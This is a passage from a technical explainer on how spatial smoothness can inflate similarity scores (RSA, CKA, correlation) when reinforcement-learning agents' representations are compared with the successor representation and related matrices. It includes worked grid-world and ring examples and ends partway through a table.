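# Spatial smoothness and inflated similarity scores when agents' representations are compared with analytical matrices

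## Comparing an agent's activity with a matrix computed from its environment

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most modern agents are neural networks, and a trained network does not come with a description of what it has learned. It may contain a map of the agent's surroundings, a forecast of where the agent will go next, or only a set of responses that happen to work. To find out which, researchers often record the network's activity at every place where the agent can stand, use the environment's known rules to compute a matrix that describes its structure, and measure how similar the two are. They then treat a high similarity score as evidence that the agent learned that structure.

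This inference can fail because the network's activity and the computed matrix usually both change gradually from one place to the next, which can give them a high similarity score even if they have little else in common.

### A small grid world and an agent in it

A grid world is a simulated room made of square cells. The agent occupies one cell, or position, at a time. On each time step it tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays in place if it hits a wall. At each position it receives an observation, which might be its coordinates, a picture of the nearby cells or an arbitrary list of numbers. One or more positions hold a reward. Researchers like these environments because they are small enough for exact calculation. A 5-by-5 grid, for example, has n = 25 positions, and researchers know the probability of every move because they set the rules.

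Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a grid of this size. The observation at each position was its own list of ten numbers. The network received a record of an exploratory walk and then a query position, from which it had to choose a good move toward the reward. To study what the network had learned, they read out the activity of its 512 units for each query position and stacked the results into a matrix, one row per position. In general, this matrix X, the agent representation, has n rows and d columns, where n is the number of positions and d is the number of units.

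For a network without memory, one reading per position is enough when the rest of the input stays fixed. If the network has a running memory, its activity at a position also depends on how the agent got there, so researchers usually let the agent walk around for a long time and average the recorded activity at each position. Averaging removes whatever does not depend on position, such as the time since the last reward, and leaves noisier rows for positions the agent seldom visited.

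### The reference matrices

The agent's activity is compared with a reference matrix that has one row and one column for each position. The most common choice is the successor representation (SR), which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of future visits to position j by an agent that starts at position i, with later visits counting for less.

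Two ingredients fix it. The transition matrix P holds the probability of going from each position to each other position in one step. It combines the rules of the grid with the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which the agent picks each action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later visits lose weight: a visit t steps ahead counts γ^t. Since the matrix power P^t holds the probabilities of being at each position after t steps, the SR is the sum

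M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)^-1,

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's presence at its starting position. Some authors leave that first visit out. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, subtract I from the formula for this reason, which changes only the diagonal.

The SR depends on the agent's policy as well as its environment. In an example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the SR entry from the agent's position to a distant one on the way to the goal is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it follows the best route. Under the best-route policy, entries for positions off that route drop to zero. Comparing a trained agent with the SR therefore involves choosing whether P describes a random walker's behaviour or the agent's own.

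Fang and Rajan used a simpler reference, the path-distance kernel γ^D, where D is the number of steps on the shortest path between two positions. The kernel raises γ to this power for each pair of positions, so its value is 1 for a position with itself and shrinks by a factor of γ with each further step. A kernel based on straight-line distance d is even simpler but ignores walls. One example is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, used a matrix of how much any two states differ in their rewards and transitions.

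A square of four cells is enough to show how these matrices differ. The agent picks each of the four moves with equal probability, and we set γ = 0.8 and σ = 1. We compute the row for the top-left cell, first in an open square and then with a wall between the two top cells.

| From top left to | SR, open | SR, wall | γ^D, open | γ^D, wall | Straight-line kernel, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
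| top left | 2.33 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bottom left | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| bottom right | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| top right | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

In the open square, all three reference matrices rank the cell itself first, its two neighbours next and the diagonal cell last. Adding the wall reduces the SR entry for the top-right cell to about a quarter of its open-square value and the path-distance entry by about a third, but leaves the straight-line kernel unchanged.

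Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, made the same three-way comparison for place cells, the neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. In an open room, the SR predicts essentially the same firing pattern as the straight-line model, a Gaussian bump around one spot. At an obstacle, however, the SR and path-length patterns stay mostly on one side, while the straight-line model's pattern extends across it. On a track where the animal habitually runs in one direction, only the SR pattern stretches against the direction of travel, because only the SR depends on the policy.

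### Why an agent might learn the successor representation

One reason to expect an agent to represent the SR is that it is useful. If R lists the reward at each position, then the product MR gives the value of each position, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. When the reward moves, an agent that holds M can work out the new values at once. Dayan originally argued that what an agent learns at one position should generalise to another to the extent that the two lead to similar places, and that a good representation should make such positions similar.

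That argument is about what an agent should learn, but there is also some theory about what training produces. In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) studied temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects its estimate of a position's value using its own estimate for the next position. Each correction passes through P, so the estimates take on the structure of P during training, even in an environment with no reward. Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the full outcome before correcting, does not have this effect in their analysis.

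They then gave the network many side tasks, each of which was to predict the value of a randomly drawn reward. In the limit of infinitely many tasks, the learned features converge to M multiplied by a random matrix. If the random rewards are independent and there are many units, the inner products between the rows of X then approach M times its own transpose, so on this account a good match with the SR is to be expected.

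However, the result holds for an idealised network whose output weights stay fixed throughout training. With an ordinary single task and rare rewards, the network can shrink its output weights towards zero, and then its features stop changing. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights vary in a four-room grid world, one feature first resembled a smooth wave over the grid and later became jagged. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also links the features to the training method. Under temporal-difference learning, they converge to the leading patterns of P if certain conditions hold. For a random walk on a grid, these are also the leading patterns of M, because the two matrices share their eigenvectors in the same order.

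Neuroscience also gives a reason to test this hypothesis. Stachenfeld and colleagues argue that the hippocampus encodes the SR, and *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) reports that agents with an added prediction objective develop changes in activity that resemble those in animals. Many researchers would find the hypothesis satisfying to confirm, which is a good reason to examine the test carefully.

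### Spatial smoothness

Spatial smoothness, which statisticians call positive spatial autocorrelation, is the tendency of nearby positions to have similar values, as on a temperature map. In an agent's representation, it means that the rows of X for adjacent positions are more similar to each other than the rows for distant positions are.

The SR is smooth because neighbouring positions share most of their likely futures. An agent one cell to the left will probably pass through much the same places in the next twenty steps. The formula makes this exact. Rearranged, it reads M = I + γPM, so for any two different positions i and j,

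M(i, j) = γ × (the average of M(k, j) over the positions k where the agent may be one step after i).

Each value in a column, except the peak at j, is a slightly shrunken average of the values next to it. At γ = 0 the SR is the identity matrix, which has no smoothness, and as γ approaches 1 the peaks broaden until they cover the room. The path-distance kernel is smooth simply because one step changes the distance to any target by at most one, so the entries for neighbouring positions never differ by more than a factor of γ.

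The agent's activity usually varies smoothly across space too, and much of this smoothness can come from the input. Adjacent cells have nearly equal coordinates and offer nearly the same view. Fang and Rajan deliberately gave nearby positions correlated observations. A network layer is ordinarily a continuous function of its input, so similar observations tend to produce similar activity, both before and after training. Memory adds to the smoothness. If activity carries traces of the last several steps, the averages for two neighbouring cells draw on many of the same parts of the agent's path.

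An agent's activity and the matrix computed from its environment are normally both spatially smooth, but this is not guaranteed. An agent that receives an unrelated code for every position starts with no smoothness, so any that develops must come from its memory or training.

### What a high score can mean

The comparison produces a single number, usually a Pearson correlation, a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score, or a centered kernel alignment (CKA) score. The inference at issue is that if the score is high, the agent learned the matrix. That statement can mean three different things.

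- The agent's activity depends on position. Different positions produce different activity, in any arrangement.
- The activity varies smoothly with position. Nearby positions produce similar activity.
- The activity has the structure specific to the reference matrix, such as the drop at a wall or the stretch against the direction of travel.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and it is easy to build a network that satisfies only the weaker ones. If every position has its own random pattern of activity, the activity depends on position but is not smooth. If one unit's activity grows with the column number and another's with the row number, the activity is smooth, but it contains no predictions and no information about the walls. Researchers who say that an agent has learned the SR mean the third claim, but a high score may require only the second to be true.

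Fang and Rajan found a version of this problem in their own network. They could decode the value of each position from the network's activity with high accuracy, but accuracy was even higher when they redefined value by straight-line distance to the goal, although the agent can only move along the grid. They concluded that values could be decoded because the network encoded the geometry of the room, not because it computed values.

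The third claim is more informative in some rooms than in others. In an open room with a randomly moving agent, the SR and a suitably wide Gaussian are so similar that "the agent learned the SR" means nearly the same thing as "the agent's activity falls off with distance."

### Null distributions, p-values and false positives

To judge whether a similarity score such as 0.6 is high, researchers compare it with a null distribution, which is the collection of scores from data in which the relationship of interest is absent. The simplest way to create such data is the shuffle test, which randomly reassigns the positions in one of the two representations and recomputes the score, perhaps 999 times.

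The p-value is the share of null scores at least as high as the real score. Researchers usually count the real score as one of the null scores, so if the real score is 0.6 and 12 of 999 shuffled scores reach it, then p = 13/1000 = 0.013. Most researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value measures how unusual the real score would be if the data had come from the process the researcher chose to generate the null distribution. It is not the probability that the agent failed to learn the matrix.

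A false positive is a significant result for unrelated data. With a threshold of 0.05, a sound test should give about 50 false positives in 1,000 unrelated pairs. If a test gives 400, its p-values are not valid.

Shuffling a map at random destroys its smoothness along with its other spatial structure, so a real score that exceeds the shuffled ones shows at most that the agent's activity is not scattered over the grid at random. Showing that the activity matches the SR in particular requires a null distribution of maps that are as smooth as the agent's but unrelated to the SR.

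## What Pearson correlation, RSA and CKA measure and ignore

On a 5-by-5 grid, the agent representation of a 512-unit network has 512 columns, while the SR has 25. The units do not naturally correspond to the SR's columns, so researchers cannot subtract one matrix from the other. The three usual scores get around this in different ways, and each is invariant to certain changes in the agent's activity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by such a change.

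Two simple codes serve as test cases. A one-hot code has one unit for each of the 25 positions, active only there, so every position is equally different from every other. A coordinate code, like the smooth example in the previous section, has one unit for the row number and one for the column number. The examples below on the 5-by-5 grid assume an open room, a randomly moving agent and γ = 0.8, so the scores follow exactly from the formulas.

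### Correlating the entries of two matrices

The simplest score lists the entries of the learned matrix A and the reference matrix B in the same order and computes their Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(a_ij − ā)(b_ij − b̄) / √[Σ(a_ij − ā)² · Σ(b_ij − b̄)²],

where ā and b̄ are the means over all entries. If every entry of A rises by the same amount, so does ā, and the differences stay the same. If every entry doubles, the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Other changes to A generally alter the score. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the entries, so it also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm of positive entries.

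This only makes sense if column j represents the same thing in both matrices, as it does when the agent has one output per position, trained to predict visits there. The units of an ordinary hidden layer come in arbitrary order, so the columns don't correspond. *Representational geometry* notes that matching the units of two systems can be difficult and generally requires a separate data set.

A correlation that includes the diagonal can also be high just because the agent tells positions apart. The one-hot code has no smoothness and no predictions, but with its units in the order of the positions, it is the identity matrix, and its entrywise correlation with the SR is 0.87. This is because its 25 ones coincide with the SR's diagonal, where the values are highest. If the diagonal is excluded, every remaining entry of the code is zero and the correlation is undefined. If the units are instead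 in random order, the expected correlation over the full matrix is zero.

### RSA: correlating distances between positions

Representational similarity analysis avoids the matching problem by comparing positions within each system first. For every pair of positions, the researcher computes how different the agent's activity is at the two, usually as the Euclidean distance between two rows of X:

D_X(i, j) = ‖x_i − x_j‖.

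The researcher then does the same for the reference, for instance with the rows of the SR, which gives a second matrix D_M. Both matrices are symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal carry information. There are n(n − 1)/2 of these, or 300 for 25 positions. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = corr(upper triangle of D_X, upper triangle of D_M).

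The four-cell square from the previous section has only six pairs of cells, so the whole calculation fits in a table. The wall is again between the two top cells.

| Pair of positions | Coordinate code | SR, open | SR, wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left, bottom left | 1.00 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| bottom left, bottom right | 1.00 | 1.94 | 2.26 |
| bottom right, top right | 1.00 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| top left, top right | 1.00 | 1.94 | 4.16 |
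| top left, bottom right | 1.41 | 2.36 | 3.38 |
| bottom left, top right | 1.41 | 2.36 | 3.38 |

In the open square, the coordinate code scores 1 with either Pearson or Spearman, because both columns have one value for neighbours and a higher one for diagonal pairs. With the wall, its Spearman score falls to 0.43, mainly because the two top cells are now the furthest apart in the SR.

RSA lets the researcher choose both the distance measure and the statistic that compares the two lists of distances, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) observe in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, for example, used one minus the Pearson correlation as the distance between neural responses, Euclidean distance for screen locations, and Spearman correlation to compare the two lists.

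The choice of distance affects what the score ignores. Doubling all the activity at one position changes Euclidean distances but not one minus the correlation. Giving each unit its own constant baseline leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, because the baseline cancels when one row is subtracted from another, but it can change one minus the correlation. If many units have a high baseline that differs from unit to unit, activity at any two positions will be strongly correlated and the whole room will look nearly uniform.

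*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends rank correlations because the measured distances may be a nonlinear function of the true ones. Ties then need care. On a 5-by-5 grid, for example, path distance takes only eight values across 300 pairs of positions. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) recommends Kendall's τ_A for references that predict such ties. It checks, for every two matrix entries, whether both matrices put them in the same order, so a predicted tie adds nothing to the reference's score.

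The researcher also chooses which rows to include before computing any score. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech networks with a two-dimensional acoustic map of vowels, which is similar to comparing an agent with a map of a room. The gap they wanted to measure, between pre-trained networks and simple spectral features, was 0.0545, but changing which vowels they included, without changing how many, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Researchers who use a grid of positions make the same kind of choice whenever they drop positions that the agent seldom visited.

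### CKA: comparing Gram matrices

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) introduced it to compare layers and networks. Its usual linear form takes three steps.

1. Subtract from each unit its mean activity over the n positions.
2. Multiply X by its own transpose to get the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, which holds the inner product of the activity at every two positions. Do the same for the reference to get L.
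3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices.

If the Gram matrix comes first, the centring can follow. With H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones, HKH is the matrix K with its row and column means removed, and

CKA = tr(HKH · HLH) / (‖HKH‖ · ‖HLH‖).

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Linear CKA scores range from 0 to 1.

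Kornblith and colleagues also give an equivalent formula in terms of units. If X and Y are the centred agent and reference features, the numerator equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every agent unit and every reference column. Units whose activity varies more therefore count for more. Having many units and few positions can also raise the score by itself. The paper does not correct for this, but later authors use a debiased version to do so.

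CKA and RSA look quite different but are closely related. The squared distance between two positions is

D²(i, j) = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j).

The first term depends only on the row and the second only on the column, so removing row and column means eliminates both and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, uses this to show that RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives the same value as linear CKA if researchers centre the distance matrices this way and compare them by cosine similarity.

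Without centring, the cosine tends to be high because distances are never negative. Williams shows that for three points in a plane it cannot fall below 1/3, even when CKA is zero. Ordinary RSA subtracts one overall mean instead of the row and column means, so this lower limit doesn't apply, but its scores still differ from CKA's. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.64 between RSA and CKA scores across a collection of models.

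### Which changes leave the scores the same

Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the agent's activity, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones but all lengths and angles are preserved. The Gram matrix does not change, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and neither do the squared Euclidean distances, which depend only on the Gram matrix. Reordering the units is a special case. Adding a constant baseline to each unit also has no effect, because it cancels in the distances and centring removes it from the Gram matrix. Multiplying all activity by a positive number a multiplies the distances by a and the Gram matrix by a², and both scores divide this out.

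| Change to the agent's activity | Entrywise Pearson | RSA, Euclidean, Pearson | RSA, Euclidean, Spearman | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by one positive number | same | same | same | same |
| Add the same constant to every entry | same | same | same | same |
| Add a different constant to each unit | changes | same | same | same |
| Reorder or rotate the units | changes | same | same | same |
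| Transform all distances by an increasing function | not applicable | changes, unless linear | same | changes in general |
| Apply an arbitrary invertible linear map | changes | changes | changes | changes |

An invertible linear map A can change the similarity score (last row), even though it loses no information and the next layer of a network could undo it. The Gram matrix becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, and AAᵀ is the identity only if A is a rotation. If one of the two units in the coordinate code becomes ten times as active, the code's linear CKA with the SR's rows on the 5-by-5 grid falls from 0.83 to 0.59. The code still contains the same coordinates, but distances between grid columns are now much larger than distances between grid rows.

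Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that a score that does so gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as rows. In a grid world with 25 positions and 512 units, for example, an untrained network and a trained one would get identical scores against any reference if both had rank 25. Using linear regression to predict the SR from those units has the same problem, since the fit will be perfect for any full-rank activity.

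Sensitivity to linear maps also means that a low score does not show that the SR is absent. *Contravariance Theory* points out that two systems can predict each other well with a linear map and still have a low RSA score. An agent might therefore contain the SR in a form that a later layer could easily read out, but score poorly because activity unrelated to the SR has a larger range.

### Different codes, same score

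The more differences a score ignores, the more codes it treats as the same. Researchers usually want a score to ignore rotations, because they do not care which unit does what. It is harder to justify ignoring everything about the distances except their order, as Spearman RSA does.

If a code's inner products follow the Gaussian straight-line kernel from the previous section, exp(−d²/2σ²), the squared distance between two activity patterns is 2 − 2exp(−d²/2σ²), which always rises with d. Distances in the coordinate code equal d. Both codes therefore put all 300 pairs in the same order, and their Spearman RSA score is exactly 1 for every width σ.

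This holds even for very narrow Gaussians, where activity patterns at neighbouring positions barely overlap and the code is practically one-hot. As σ shrinks, linear CKA between the two codes falls towards 0.29, but the Spearman score stays at 1 as long as numerical precision is high enough to resolve the tiny differences between distances. In a real network with such a code, noise would hide these differences and lower the Spearman score.

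When the reference distances grow with distance in the room, Spearman RSA gives a high score to any code whose dissimilarities also grow with it. It cannot distinguish similarity that drops off within two cells from similarity that drops off across the whole room, and this difference is much of what the SR's discount factor controls. The argument for ranks in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* is still good, because a network's nonlinearities can distort distances in ways no reference predicts. But ranks discard most of the evidence about how similarity falls off with distance, and in an open room little else distinguishes the SR from plain distance.

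### The SR as features or as a kernel

Linear CKA needs a Gram matrix for the reference, and there are two ways to get one from the SR. The first treats row i of M as the activity pattern at position i. The Gram matrix is then MMᵀ, and two positions are similar if their expected futures are similar. The second uses M itself as the Gram matrix, so two positions are similar if the agent often visits one soon after the other. Kornblith and colleagues allow any valid kernel in place of the inner product, so the matrix must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.

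M meets this condition here because the randomly moving agent's transition matrix is symmetric. If the policy has a preferred direction, M is not symmetric and therefore not a kernel, but MMᵀ is always a kernel.

The two options give quite different scores on the 5-by-5 grid:

| Agent's code | CKA with M as kernel | CKA with M as features (MMᵀ) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Coordinates | 0.62 | 0.83 |
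| The SR's own rows | 0.92 | 1.00 |

When M is used as the kernel, the one-hot code seems much closer to the SR than the coordinate code does. The order reverses when M is used as features, because the kernel is then MMᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squares of M's. The eigenvalues are the weights of the spatial patterns that make up each matrix. After centring, the broadest pattern in M, a gentle slope across the room, has about 6 times the weight of the finest one, and in MMᵀ it has about 35 times the weight. This favours the coordinate code, which consists almost entirely of broad slopes, over the one-hot code, which weights all patterns equally.

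The last row of the table also shows a problem with the kernel version. An agent whose activity reproduces the SR exactly scores 0.92, only slightly more than the one-hot code. The feature version is usually easier to justify because it matches the hypothesis that the units represent the SR's columns, and the theoretical result by Lyle and Rowland also predicts inner products that approach MMᵀ. Using M directly is reasonable if the hypothesis is about the similarities themselves. A CKA score for "the SR" is hard to interpret unless the paper reports which version it used.

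### Distances that share a position

The 300 distances in an RSA on 25 positions are not independent. If noise shifts the agent's recorded activity at one position, it changes all 24 distances to that position. Computing an ordinary p-value from 300 data points therefore overstates the evidence.

Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out how strong this dependence is for squared Euclidean distances. Suppose all true distances are zero and the noise is independent with equal variance at each position. The differences x_1 − x_2 and x_1 − x_3 share the noise at position 1, so their correlation is 0.5. The correlation between the squared distances is the square of this, 0.25. Distances with no position in common are uncorrelated.

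Each of the 300 distances has a correlation of 0.25 with 46 others, and together these correlations make the noise much larger in some directions than in others. The noise in the average of all distances has 25 times the variance of the noise in most other directions. In a further 24 directions, in which some positions move away from all the rest, the noise has 12.5 times the variance found in most directions. Ordinary RSA gives these noisy directions the same weight as the reliable ones.

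Whitened RSA corrects the weighting. Let d be the list of the agent's distances, m the list of reference distances, and V the matrix of their noise correlations, with 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 for pairs of distances that share a position and 0 elsewhere. The whitened cosine similarity is

r_w = dᵀV⁻¹m / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)].

The inverse of V gives less weight to directions with more noise. A whitened Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean and then uses the same formula. If the noise differs between positions or is correlated between them, researchers can change V to reflect this.

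In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, with between 5 and 92 conditions, Diedrichsen and colleagues counted how often each score identified the model that had generated the data. Whitening clearly improved accuracy, often almost to that of the best possible test, and the advantage grew with the number of conditions. This is good evidence for whitening when the data contain measurement noise. A network without memory or randomness always has the same activity at a given position, so it has no such noise and the argument for whitening largely doesn't apply.

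Whitened scores also need a different baseline. They are often close to 1 for most models, because any reference that puts distinct positions at a positive distance scores above zero. The recommended baseline is a null model in which all positions are equally far apart, which is the one-hot code. With independent noise and ordinary squared distances, the whitened cosine equals linear CKA, so the table above already contains this baseline. For an agent whose activity reproduces the SR's rows, the null model scores 0.63, so a competing reference that scores 0.65 would explain almost nothing beyond that.

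Noise also inflates distances, because a measured squared distance equals, on average, the true one plus the variance of the noise. Positions that the agent seldom visits therefore appear too far from everything. Cross-validated distances avoid this. The researcher measures the difference between two positions on two separate walks and multiplies the results, so that independent noise averages to zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues combine these distances with whitening and recommend this as the standard choice when the noise may be uneven.

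One of their simulations resembles the problem of spatial smoothness. They generated pure noise for four conditions in a row, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours, and compared it with two models. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both models were wrong, but under ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation, the one that grouped neighbours scored higher in 76.8% of the runs. With cross-validated distances, the split was even.

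Cross-validation works because the noise differs between repetitions. An agent's spatial smoothness is the same on every walk, so cross-validation treats it as signal and does not remove it. Whitening for independent noise does not remove it either.

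## Why two smooth representations of a grid score high

A map that changes gradually across a room consists mostly of broad patterns, and a small room has only a few of those. If the agent's activity and the SR are both smooth, most of the variance in each lies in the same few patterns. RSA and CKA give more weight to patterns with more variance, so agreement on those patterns can be enough for a high score.

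### Smooth data have wave-like principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the main patterns in a large data set. It first finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, then repeatedly finds the one that accounts for the most remaining variance and is uncorrelated with all earlier ones. For an agent representation, each pattern is a map with one number per position. These maps are the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix from the previous section, and their eigenvalues measure how much variance each map accounts for.

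Population geneticists long argued over such maps. In the late 1970s, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to human gene frequencies across whole continents and plotted each component on a map. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of particular ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) found that these shapes resemble sinusoidal artifacts that PCA generally produces when applied to spatial data. The review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* adds that similar gradients appear in models of isolation by distance at equilibrium, where populations that live closer together are more alike and no great expansion takes place.

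This makes the waves poor evidence for the migrations, though the migrations may still have happened. Even a real expansion can leave a misleading gradient. In simulations by François and colleagues, which the same review describes, the gradient often ran perpendicular to the direction the population had spread.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA on smooth signals produces oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. In their commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2024), Dyer and Kording point out that smoothness in either time or space is enough to cause this, and that very different data sets can have similar components. They also recall an older finding that PCA on images produces similar waves.

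The reason is easiest to see on a ring of n positions, which has no edges. Suppose the similarity of the agent's activity at two positions depends only on the number of steps d between them, and call it K(d). Now multiply the Gram matrix by a wave that completes k cycles around the ring, cos(2πkj/n) at position j. The two positions d steps to either side of j together contribute

K(d) · [cos(2πk(j − d)/n) + cos(2πk(j + d)/n)] = 2K(d) cos(2πkd/n) · cos(2πkj/n).

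The last factor is the original wave at position j, and everything before it is the same for every j. The multiplication therefore returns the same wave at a different size, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

a_k = Σ K(d) cos(2πkd/n), summed over d = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

If K(d) falls off slowly, the cosine of a slow wave stays close to 1 over the distances where K(d) is large, so the sum is large. The cosine of a fast wave keeps changing sign over the same distances, so the terms mostly cancel. Slow waves therefore account for most of the variance. The calculation uses only the shape of K(d), so the result is the same whether the smoothness comes from learned predictions, coordinates in the input or a blurry camera.

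Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for square lattices of any dimension, in which the components follow the waves of the lattice and the eigenvalues follow the Fourier transform of the data. In a room with walls, similarity near a wall can't depend on separation alone, so the components are only approximately waves, but the broad ones still account for most of the variance.

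### The SR has the same waves

The patterns of the SR follow from the transition matrix P. Suppose v is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ. If each position's value is replaced by the average over the positions where the agent may be one step later, the result is the same pattern multiplied by λ. After t steps the factor is λ^t, so

Mv = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …)v = v / (1 − γλ).

Each pattern of P is therefore also a pattern of M, with weight 1/(1 − γλ). Averaging over neighbours hardly changes a slow wave, so its λ is close to 1 and its weight is large. A fast wave has opposite signs at adjacent positions, which makes its λ negative and its weight less than 1.

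For a randomly moving agent in an open m-by-m room that stays in place when it hits a wall, the patterns are exactly waves. Each is a horizontal cosine times a vertical cosine. With p half-cycles across the room and q half-cycles down it,

λ = ½[cos(πp/m) + cos(πq/m)].

These waves are the spatial modes of the open grid, and adding them in the right amounts gives any map on it. The uniform map, p = q = 0, always has the largest weight in M, but centring removes it. On the 5-by-5 grid, the slowest remaining mode is high at one wall and low at the opposite one. Its weight is 3.6 at γ = 0.8 and 7.1 at γ = 0.95, while the finest mode, close to a checkerboard, has a weight of about 0.6 in both cases. MMᵀ squares these weights, so the ratio of the slowest mode's weight to the finest's grows from about 35 at γ = 0.8 to almost 160 at γ = 0.95.

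Stachenfeld and colleagues use the same fact in their theory of grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at locations forming a regular lattice. They note that γ changes only the weights, so one set of modes serves every planning horizon. They also discuss simulations in which Dordek and colleagues applied PCA to place cells with simple Gaussian firing fields. The resulting components are mathematically related to the SR's modes and have a similar layout in a rectangular room, even though the Gaussian cells encode no predictions. This similarity is a minor complication for a theory of grid cells but a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a similarity score to show that an agent learned the SR.

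### CKA compares two lists of weights

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Let u_i and a_i be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the agent's centred Gram matrix, and w_j and b_j those of the reference. Then

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · w_j)² / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_j²).

The squared dot product is the overlap between two patterns. It is 1 if they are the same up to sign and 0 if they are uncorrelated. When the agent and the reference have the same modes, each pattern overlaps only with its twin, and the double sum reduces to

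CKA = Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²).

The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of non-negative numbers. If a single mode holds at least 90% of the squared weight in both lists, the score is at least 0.90 however the rest is distributed, because the other modes cannot lower it. The same is true if a pair of modes holds that share and each list divides it evenly between the two, as usually happens in square rooms and rings.

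The sign of a pattern doesn't matter either. Two individual smooth maps can be strongly negatively correlated if one contains the other's wave upside down, but squaring the overlap makes this count as similarity.

The formula explains the linear CKA of 0.83 reported in the previous section between the coordinate code on the 5-by-5 grid and the SR's rows at γ = 0.8. A straight ramp across five cells has 99% of its variance in the slowest wave, so the code consists almost entirely of the two slowest modes, one horizontal and one vertical. These modes hold 70% of the squared weight in the SR's list, and 0.83 is close to the square root of 0.70. At γ = 0.95 they hold 91%, and the same code's score rises to 0.95, although the agent is no closer to predicting anything.

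Kornblith and colleagues trained two image classifiers on the same pictures from different random starting points and found that the networks agreed mainly on the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The second-to-last layer had about ten such patterns, the same as the number of picture classes, so these patterns probably reflected something the networks had learned. In a grid world, however, the dominant patterns may already be in the agent's input.

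Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, ran into the same weighting problem when they compared transformers with state-space models, another kind of language model. One direction dominates the variance in the transformers, while the variance in the state-space models is spread more evenly, and linear CKA is very sensitive to this difference. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whitened each network's activity, rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance. They estimated the rescaling from 10,000 tokens of general text and then applied it to the smaller samples they wanted to compare. They note that estimating it from those small samples would have made every sample uniform and the comparison trivial.

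If a researcher has only one small grid, whitening over the same 25 positions makes CKA ignore all invertible linear maps, so it can no longer distinguish full-rank representations. To make whitening useful, the researcher would need to estimate the rescaling from activity in other environments.

### An agent that only knows its position on a ring

A ring of eight positions is small enough to check all of this by hand. The agent moves one step clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. The network has two units, whose activities at position j are cos(2πj/8) and sin(2πj/8), so the eight activity patterns are equally spaced points on a circle. These patterns indicate where the agent is and contain no predictions.

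The ring has seven modes besides the uniform map, which centring removes. Six are waves with one, two or three cycles, with a cosine and a sine for each number of cycles. The seventh is a wave with four cycles, which alternates between high and low.

| Cycles around the ring | Modes | λ | Weight in M | Weight in MMᵀ | Weight in the agent's Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.75 | 7.56 | 4 |
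| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
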